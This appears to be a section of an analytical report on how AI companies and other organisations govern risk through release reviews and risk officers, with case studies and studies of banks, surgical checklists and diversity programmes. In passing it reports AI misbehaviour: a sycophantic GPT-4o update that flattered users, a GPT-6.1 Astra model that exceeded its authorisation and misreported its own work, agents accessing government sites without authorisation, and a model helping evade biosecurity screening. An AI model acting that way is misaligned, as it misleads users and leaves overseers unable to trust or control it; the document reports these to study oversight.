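The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A reviewer who often recommends delay can therefore be reappointed only by the people whose launches are being delayed. OpenAI partly offsets this by promising to document the group's reasoning and to give employees who ask a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Leadership can overrule the group, but in most cases it would be hard to do so without the staff knowing.

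The choice of three risk areas matters as much as the procedure. The first version of the framework also covered persuasion (AI that manipulates what people believe). OpenAI dropped it in 2025 because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm, and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI (2026) has since included manipulation in a separate governance framework, published to show how it meets Californian and European rules, although the company still treats the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

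### Who decides at other companies

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) describes a similar process. Staff look for early signs of dangerous ability and carry out a deeper assessment if they find any. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the results with a recommendation, which must include an argument that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. Those executives make the final decision.

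Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for a model that reaches a "critical capability level". A governance body must accept the safety case before general release. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research and product teams assess the residual risk, with help from reviewers in other fields where needed. A leadership team can then ask for more testing, require further protections or approve the release.

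Three of the four companies thus leave the final decision on release to executives, and at Google DeepMind outside assessors could not tell who makes it. A reasonable argument for leaving it to executives is that they can weigh a risk against everything else the company is doing and can be held responsible for the result. The drawback is that the review can stop a launch only if somebody who is also responsible for revenue agrees.

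### Review boards outside the large AI developers

Many organisations that build or use AI on a smaller scale have set up similar committees. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. They chose practitioners over executives because practitioners were more likely to have been through a review. Eight of the 17 worked with a review board, including all four in health care and both in finance.

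The boards differed widely in what they reviewed, how much authority they had and how long they took. Four reviewed every algorithm, though the two in finance gave risky ones more attention. Two read only documentation, and one health-care board reviewed a tool when its developers asked. Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead. The three that could not included the only government board and the only one in a technology company. One interviewee in finance said that low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month, while a health-care interviewee described a process of more than a year for tools used with electronic health records.

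Almost none of the interviewees could say whether their board worked. Some counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, but no one had a threshold for success. One judged their board by the absence of public failures, which could also be due to luck. Two wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught, which would be more informative, although the number would also rise if developers became more careless. One interviewee said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because ordinary performance measures didn't capture what they had prevented.

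Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they base this on the opinions of people who work with such boards. They contacted 35 people, partly through a conference on fairness and accountability, and those who agreed to talk probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. The researchers did not measure harm before or after a board existed. The interviews are better evidence about the obstacles to governance. Thirteen of the 17 people interviewed mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said their colleagues thought governance lost the company money by slowing development.

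### How indifference survives a mandatory review

A team can submit a required form without thinking about the answers. If the section for unusual observations is blank, reviewers can't tell whether the testers looked carefully and found nothing or didn't look. One board in Hadley and colleagues' study used to make developers present their reports in person, but switched to asynchronous review because the meetings had become too burdensome. This saves time, but reviewers lose the chance to ask a follow-up question in person and notice that the developer doesn't know the answer.

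When a safety review covers only some risks, employees can ignore the others and still appear to have done their jobs. A team can pass every required test and ship a harmful product if nobody has written a test for that harm, and an employee who doesn't care about the problem has no reason to suggest one. OpenAI's framework is deliberately narrow so that rare catastrophes get serious attention, but staff may treat approval under it as approval of the whole product.

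Changes classified as minor skip the review altogether. The team that classifies a change is usually the team that wants to release it, so it is tempted to call the change minor. Suppose that ten of the changes a company makes in a year would cause harm, and that its review stops 73% of the harmful changes submitted to it. If all ten go to review, it stops about seven. If product teams label four of them as minor, it stops only about four, but the review will still look effective in the company's records.

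Reviewers also depend on what the product team sends them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, and the company decides when a launch warrants outside testing. Even without trying to deceive reviewers, a careless team can give them incomplete evidence by running familiar tests that the last model passed and leaving out a strange result that would take a week to explain.

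### Four cases of failure

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with an unreleased OpenAI model in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it said the wider launch in 2023 had been reviewed.

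The mandatory review failed in this case because nobody sent the product to the reviewers, so they had no chance to find problems. Escalation was also weak, since it depended on one person choosing to speak up. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of the tests when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. A technical barrier, such as a system that won't serve a new model to users without a recorded approval, would have made the review much harder to skip.

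OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, before release, and some reviewers noticed the problem. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that automated tests looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The release process included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout.

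Detection partly worked, and so did escalation, since the people making the decision knew of the testers' doubts, but they launched the update anyway. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, which shows that the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to its risk.

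In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. One passage allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and removed them. Within weeks it said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and in October it announced new parental controls.

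The problem was written down in the document that the reviewers approved. It isn't public whether they read the passage and accepted it, or each assumed that another department had checked it. Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies. If the reviewers agreed with the passage, a fifth signature from someone with the same outlook would not have helped. If they skimmed it, one named person responsible for the sections on children would have been better than four departments responsible for everything.

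The fourth case is Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks, which Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported in May 2025. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually decide immediately and list the requirements to meet before launch. The teams themselves would then confirm that they had met the requirements. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. But internal documents that NPR saw showed that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation replaced manual reviews.

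Meta's plan has some merit. An automated system applies the same rules every time, whereas human reviewers may get bored after hundreds of forms or favor a popular executive's project. If the system handles routine cases, human reviewers have more time for hard ones. The weak point is the questionnaire. An employee who doesn't see a risk will answer "no" when asked about it, and the system will approve the product based on that answer. A human reviewer might catch the omission by asking an unexpected question. Meta could measure this problem by having human reviewers check a random sample of automatically approved products and counting how often they disagree with the approval.

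### Releases that companies held back

OpenAI's rules led it to pause some model training in August 2026. Its framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It stopped one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development in response to safety concerns.

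OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter security rather than halting it completely. It described the evidence as preliminary, so it could argue that the model had not yet clearly crossed the threshold. It is also hard to know how much the written rule contributed, because a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had already embarrassed OpenAI. The company told reporters that Astra was not involved and that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but it also said that the incident had made the work more urgent. Such a rule is easier to follow just after a public scare than when it would stop a popular product and there has been no recent incident.

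In the clearest case of a withheld release, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also tended not to check back with users for further directions.

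NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the company's own researchers had voiced concerns. The delay therefore seems to have depended on both test results and the researchers' willingness to speak up. Jain explained the delay publicly, but under the framework the chief executive or a designate decides whether to release a model. Her statement doesn't reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay or whether anyone argued against it.

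As with GPT-4o, people at OpenAI were uneasy about how the model behaved rather than what it was capable of. OpenAI had no test that could quantify that concern when it released the GPT-4o update in 2025, but it had such tests by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published three weeks before the delay, includes evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work, as well as alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A result that is worse than the last model's is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and it gives an executive who doesn't personally care about deception a concrete reason to wait.

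However, much else had changed between the two decisions. A model that acts on a user's computer can do more damage by exceeding its instructions than a flattering chatbot can in a few days. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet the US president. Better tests probably made the delay easier to justify, but nobody can say whether OpenAI would have delayed the model without outside pressure. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

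The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, and its review produced a smaller but better documented success. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It had tested an early variant with the external filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse to help people evade screening. The model rarely did, and earlier models had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

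All three steps are visible here, and none depended on an OpenAI employee noticing the flaw. The public may still have become only slightly safer, because every version with the full production safeguards had refused the requests. SecureBio had found a weak inner layer of protection behind an outer layer that worked. The weakness was worth fixing because attackers sometimes get past filters, and a review of only the finished product would have missed it. But SecureBio delivered its final report only four days before the launch, so a more serious discovery at that stage would have forced OpenAI to choose between a quick repair and a public delay.

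David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years of working on safety, called its culture "broken" in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Robinson argued that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI companies need standards like those for nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company can stop one bad release and still have a process that relies too heavily on catching problems in the final weeks.

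In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations, for defensive security work. It did so mainly because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, which attackers could have used before anyone repaired them. According to the model's system card, the decision did not follow from any requirement in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of the company's leadership, and a less cautious leadership could have released the model to everyone under the same policy.

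The restriction also benefited Anthropic by drawing attention to the model's abilities and giving the company a reason to work closely with large customers. These benefits make the decision weaker evidence of what the company would do if caution only hurt it, though they don't make the decision insincere. GPT-6.1 is a harder test of this, because OpenAI had to admit that a new model was in some ways worse than the old one.

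### Two studies of a surgical checklist

None of these cases shows how often a mandatory review prevents harm. Surgery offers a better-measured comparison, because hospitals have introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at known dates and counted deaths and complications before and after. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether anyone has counted the sponges.

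Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province. They compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals and found almost no change.

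| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A reduction near 20% would be well worth a check that takes a few minutes. But the data do rule out an effect in Ontario as large as the one at the eight hospitals.

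Part of the gap may exist because the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so its estimate would have included the effect of any other improvement during the same months. Staff also knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful in general. The Ontario study also compared periods before and after adoption, but it used routine records from many more operations, so observation is less likely to have affected its results.

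Ontario also had less room for improvement, since its death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the eight hospitals. This can't be the whole explanation, because Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell at their wealthier hospitals too.

For release reviews, the most important explanation is how people used the checklist. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist with training and feedback from the researchers. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one in nearly all operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely reason for its result was that many teams had not really carried out the checks. A hospital's reported figures would be the same even if a nurse ticked every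 box after the operation.

The first study gives him some support. Haynes and colleagues had observers record whether surgical teams carried out six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Even in motivated hospitals with researchers present, teams still omitted at least one step for 43% of patients. This makes near-perfect compliance across a province hard to believe, unless compliance meant completing the form.

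Studies of surgical checklists are more informative about the routine parts of a release review, such as confirming that testers ran the right tests on the right version of the model, than about the final decision on whether to release it. A surgical checklist mostly reminds people to do things that everyone agrees they should do and that take a few minutes, whereas delaying a release may mean giving up months of revenue because of a risk that the company's own experts disagree about.

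For those routine parts, an AI company could observe the work as well as the paperwork, as Haynes and colleagues did. It might pick one release in ten at random, have an independent team repeat a few of the tests, and ask the reviewers to explain a result from the report they approved. If the repeated tests often give different results, or the reviewers don't recognise the result they are asked about, the company has found a problem that a 99% completion rate would not show.

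## Risk officers and other standing oversight roles

A release review ends when the product ships. Between reviews, somebody still has to follow up strange results, ask why a test is overdue and notice when a harmless feature has become risky. Employees who don't care about the risk won't do this, and those who do may assume it is another team's job. A standing role, such as risk officer, assigns the work to one person, who is meant to feel responsible for it. In the earlier calculation about employee silence, one employee who felt responsible was as useful as ten who didn't.

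A risk officer's effect on product risk depends on the powers that come with the post. A duty to look for problems helps with detection, because a risk officer who ignores a flaw is failing at the job, while an engineer who ignores it may still meet every target. A right to information helps with escalation, because the officer can demand test results instead of waiting for someone to volunteer them. Only the power to block a release lets the officer directly stop a flawed product from going out. A company can assign the duty without granting that power, in which case an officer who finds a flaw has to persuade the same executives as everyone else.

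The officer can also be as indifferent to risk as anyone else, or may come to see the job as helping the company launch products. Colleagues may take less care once risk is someone else's responsibility. Research on banks has found signs of both problems.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic was the only company that scored well for having an executive risk officer in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. GovAI notes that the company has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first policy in 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

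Under version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, including making sure the work gets enough resources. The officer also approves decisions about models, receives reports of breaches, checks major contracts against the policy, decides what unclear passages mean and proposes amendments.

The officer's main power concerns the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy requires its experts to publish an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models every three to six months, after colleagues have looked for weaknesses in a draft. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's development and release plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, says the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have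 undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect their behaviour almost everywhere. No single test score can settle such a claim, so the quality of the review depends a good deal on how hard the officer questions the people who wrote it.

Both must approve the report, so the officer seems to have a veto, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

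The officer can also trigger one check, an external review, without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's policy requires this review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to assess the risk. The chief executive therefore cannot cancel the review by disagreeing with the officer.

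The policy is less clear about the officer's independence, and doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. A co-founder probably finds it easier than a middle manager to refuse a chief executive, but also has a large personal stake in the company's success. The officer's duties also fit together awkwardly, because the same person interprets the rules and approves decisions under them. Banks have had similar trouble defining the post. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes how some risk teams wanted to be expert advisers on business decisions while others wanted formal control over performance, and it warns that people may expect one and get the other.

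In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have understated what the model could do. The company judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months, reasonably arguing that frequent deadlines left its staff less time to improve the tests. But a company can end a breach by relaxing the rule, and an officer responsible for both compliance and amendments will sometimes be tempted to do so. The board's approval of amendments is the main protection against this.

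The post also covers only catastrophic risks, so an AI assistant that regularly gives slightly wrong medical doses falls outside this part of the officer's job. In companies that make ordinary AI products, such problems often go to a responsible-AI lead, who may write standards, train staff and advise product teams without being able to stop a launch.

### Banks with stronger risk functions

One officer at one company is too small a sample to establish whether such posts reduce risk. American banks are a better test because they appointed risk officers at different times and gave them very different amounts of power.

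Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. These were the publicly traded companies among the 100 largest at the end of 2007, and they held 78% of the US banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers used company filings to collect six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
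- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

They combined the six into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in a set of measures as possible. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide whether pay mattered more than committee meetings. However, the weights reflect how the six facts vary together, which may have little to do with how much each reduces risk.

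Pay is supposed to indicate the officer's power. American companies had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that any risk officer outside the top five earned slightly less than the fifth. This probably made some weak officers look more powerful than they were, which would make a real benefit harder to detect.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year:

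Tail risk = −(average daily return on the worst 5% of days).

In a year of about 250 trading days, this covers the worst 12 or 13. The average was 0.047, meaning a fall of 4.7% per day on those days. Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as a bank's real losses, but unlike a company's own incident counts, they don't look worse just because detection has improved.

After adjusting for size, profitability, capital and other differences, Ellul and Yerramilli found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index went with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the figure was 13.2%. For an average bank, this would mean a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%, which is a useful reduction but still leaves large losses.

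Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis, with fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. In those years, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10.6% lower tail risk. The researchers advise caution about the size of the crisis effects because this comparison did not account for lasting differences between banks. Adding ten prominent investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, did not change the results for share returns and tail risk.

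The banks with stronger controls may simply have been more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks suffered heavy losses in 1998 during a financial crisis in Russia, but those with the highest tail risk that year did not strengthen their risk functions the most, and their risk functions scored lower than those of other banks over the following decade. Some banks apparently had an aggressive culture that persisted after the crisis, and such a culture could produce both weak controls and large losses.

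Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that stays constant. It can't rule out a change of attitude, such as when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's later index score from the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. Banks whose peers had strengthened their risk functions tended to have higher scores in later years, but the peers' appointments shouldn't directly change a bank's own losses in 2008. The part of each bank's score that its peers' behaviour predicted was also associated with lower tail risk.

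This makes it less likely that banks' caution alone explains the relationship, but the method would give misleading results if banks of similar size had something else in common. Congress lifted some restrictions on banks in 1999, for example, and large and small banks may have used their new freedom differently. Another test, which allowed for the influence of past losses on both controls and current risk, gave the same result. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole relationship, but they believe that such changes matter in practice and that the two explanations are hard to separate.

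It is also unclear which part of the index mattered. When the researchers replaced it with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board committee's quality, the officer's pay was mainly associated with higher profits during the crisis, and the committee's quality with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and higher share returns. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, they found no reliable connection between either measure alone and tail risk. An AI company that hired a well-paid risk officer and changed nothing else would copy only part of what the study measured.

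### Banks that appointed risk officers and took more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a more worrying conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a study of how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a loan, a share price or a currency, and a bank can use it to protect itself or to gamble.

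Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to use traditional futures and forwards, according to the University of Toronto's account of the study. This difference suggests that the banks were not merely expanding their trading, which would probably have increased their use of both.

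The best-known example is JPMorgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. Figures reported by Newswise imply that the assets underlying its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold by 2008. But the whole market for credit derivatives also grew enormously in those years, so JPMorgan's growth is weak evidence of the officer's effect, and the comparison across banks is better evidence.

Pernell and colleagues suggest two reasons why an officer hired to control risk might increase it. The first is that the officers had a goal other than reducing risk. Risk experts had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s but lost it during the 1990s boom, when bankers saw less need for them. To show their value, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits. They now aimed to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank earns for the amount of risk it takes. An expert with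 this aim may see unused room below a risk limit as waste. Newswise describes officers who wanted to shrink banks' safety cushions and saw derivatives as a way to bring risk close to the permitted maximum.

These officers may have been careful and honest, doing exactly what the bank rewarded with models that underestimated rare disasters. An AI company could make the same mistake as the bank by judging its risk officer on how quickly products pass review. The officer would then have a reason to look for the fewest safeguards that make a launch acceptable. Every product would be just under the limit for acceptable risk, so a flaw in that limit would matter more.

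The other explanation is "moral licensing", psychologists' term for people's tendency to allow themselves worse behaviour after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues argue that organisations can act similarly. Once a bank had appointed a senior officer to oversee risk, managers of trading desks could feel that the bank was dealing with it and police their own trades less carefully. Other executives may also have contributed. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), an earlier paper on the same events, stresses the influence of other powerful groups and mentions chief executives and fund managers in its subtitle.

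The derivatives data can't show what traders were thinking, so both mechanisms are interpretations. The order of events is also uncertain. A bank that planned to trade more complex derivatives had good reason to hire someone who understood them, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions the following year. Kim Pernell told the University of Toronto that many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers before the crisis but didn't get into nearly as much trouble. She wondered whether the Canadian officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors had controlled them better.

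### Why the bank studies disagree

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they compared different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli scored how senior and well paid the officer was and how active the board committee was. By their broad definition, only 40% of banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one can't explain differences between banks in the later years. Many banks created the post without putting it near the top of the company, since even in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

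The outcomes also differ. A bank can hold more derivatives without losing more on its worst days, especially if some of the contracts offset others. Ellul and Yerramilli found almost no practical connection between how much a bank traded derivatives and its tail risk. The findings once conflicted more directly, because a draft of the same study (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) reported that banks with high scores traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. The later version, which allowed for the disproportionate trading of the very largest banks, found no statistically significant difference.

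A simple calculation shows how both results could be true. *The numbers are illustrative.* Suppose that product teams catch 60% of serious problems by themselves, and that a new risk officer catches 30% of those they miss. If the teams stay as careful as before, the company now catches 72%. If they relax, the total falls, and the company becomes worse off than it was without the officer once the teams' own share drops below about 43%. But a weak officer might catch only 10% of what the teams miss. In that case the company is worse off as soon as the teams' share drops below about 56%. In general, if the teams caught a share *t* before the appointment and the officer catches a share *o* of the rest, the break-even point for the teams is

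(*t* − *o*) / (1 − *o*).

A risk officer's title alone may make colleagues less careful, but how much the officer reduces risk depends on what they have the power to do. An impressive title with little power is therefore the most dangerous combination, because even slight complacency among colleagues can outweigh the few problems the officer catches.

A third study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), tested what happens when the law requires banks to have a risk officer or committee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, the study compared banks that had to add an officer or committee with banks that already had one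 when the law passed, and banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it.

Risk fell after the law, but the study found no evidence that the officers or committees caused the fall. The first comparison gave weak evidence that officers increased risk, and the second found no effect. The objection that cautious banks choose stronger controls applies less to this study than to the others, because the law required the controls.

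| | What the researchers compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Weaker and stronger risk functions at 72 banks | Share-price falls on the worst days | Smaller falls with a stronger function |
| Pernell and colleagues | Presence of a chief risk officer at 157 banks | Use of derivatives | More of the riskiest kinds with an officer |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Officers and committees that a law required, at 94 banks | Share-price swings and falls on the worst days | No reliable effect |

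Risk officers may still be useful despite this result. The sample was small, especially near the $50 billion limit, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also excluded banks that failed or were bought, which may have removed some of the cases where a good officer would have mattered most. They could not tell from public filings whether an officer had the expertise and reporting line that the law required. The banks that waited for a legal order were probably those that wanted an officer least.

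For that reason, the study is probably the best guide to what would happen if a law only required every AI company to appoint a risk officer. Reluctant companies would create the post and give it as little influence as they could. Balasubramanyan and colleagues themselves suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having an officer or a committee. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points to JPMorgan, a large bank that had both and still lost $6 billion that year through a flawed trading strategy in its London investment office.

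### Responsibility compared with training

A company worried about indifferent staff could try to change their attitudes instead of appointing someone. The best-known comparison of these two approaches comes from corporate diversity programmes. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined a survey of when 708 American workplaces introduced various programmes with the workforce figures that employers report to the federal government. The data covered 1971 to 2002 and showed how the share of women and Black people in management changed after each programme began.

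Programmes meant to reduce managers' bias, through diversity training or by grading managers on diversity, did least to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came after employers made somebody responsible, by setting up a diversity committee, employing full-time diversity staff or adopting a plan with goals. After an employer set up a committee, the odds of being a manager rose by about 19% for white women, 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men.

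Training and the other programmes also worked better at workplaces that had assigned responsibility. A manager can forget a course, but it is harder to ignore a colleague who asks every quarter why the figures haven't improved. This is encouraging for a company with indifferent employees, because they have to answer the colleague even if they don't care.

Frank Dobbin co-wrote both this study and the one on bank derivatives, and their seemingly conflicting results can be reconciled by looking at what the staff wanted. The diversity staff wanted the outcome that the researchers measured. The bank officers, according to Dobbin and his colleagues, wanted higher returns for a given risk, while the researchers measured exposure to dangerous contracts. People can evidently get more of whatever they are responsible for, so the company has to define that responsibility carefully.

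The comparison with AI products is limited. A diversity officer can use yearly counts of an employer's managers to show doubters that there is a problem, but no equally simple figure exists for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. An AI risk officer may also have to ask a company to give up a profitable product, which promoting a wider range of people seldom requires. The study followed workplaces over time, but employers chose their own programmes, and some may have appointed diversity staff because their leaders had already decided to promote more women and Black employees.

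The lesson probably applies best to frequent problems that a company can count, such as wrong doses, overdue safety tests or unresolved complaints. An officer who circulates each product team's figures within the company can put pressure on people who have no interest in safety. A quarterly count of rare disasters would usually be zero whether or not the officer had done anything, so a zero would be little reason for reassurance.

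### Ethics staff in technology companies

Before AI companies had safety frameworks, some technology companies employed people to deal with the ethics of their products. Three interview studies describe what these people could achieve. The studies are now dated, and the people they describe mostly dealt with ordinary harms such as bias rather than catastrophic risks. But the studies are among the few first-hand accounts of such roles.

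For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for staff in Silicon Valley whose job was to take charge of ethics. The ethics owners' colleagues believed that talented engineers could work out ethical questions for themselves, that problems have technical solutions and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. An ethics owner could make progress with a concern that fitted these beliefs, such as one that a software tool or a checklist could address, but it was much harder to argue that a profitable product was a bad idea. The engineer at a payday lender in Widder and colleagues' study was in much the same position, although he had no ethics title.

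Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. They found that companies most often acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or the prospect of regulation. Responsibility was often unclear, and much of the work depended on individuals who took it on without reward. Such a company has no real standing role, because the work stops when a committed employee gives up or leaves.

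Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They describe the interviewees as "ethics entrepreneurs" who had to sell their ideas to product teams, even when ethics was in their job description. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships their influence depended on. Those who raised concerns took on personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

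All three studies relied on people willing to talk about their work, and frustrated staff may have been keener to do so. The studies also can't show how many harmful products these people prevented. But later interviews by Hadley and colleagues describe similar obstacles.

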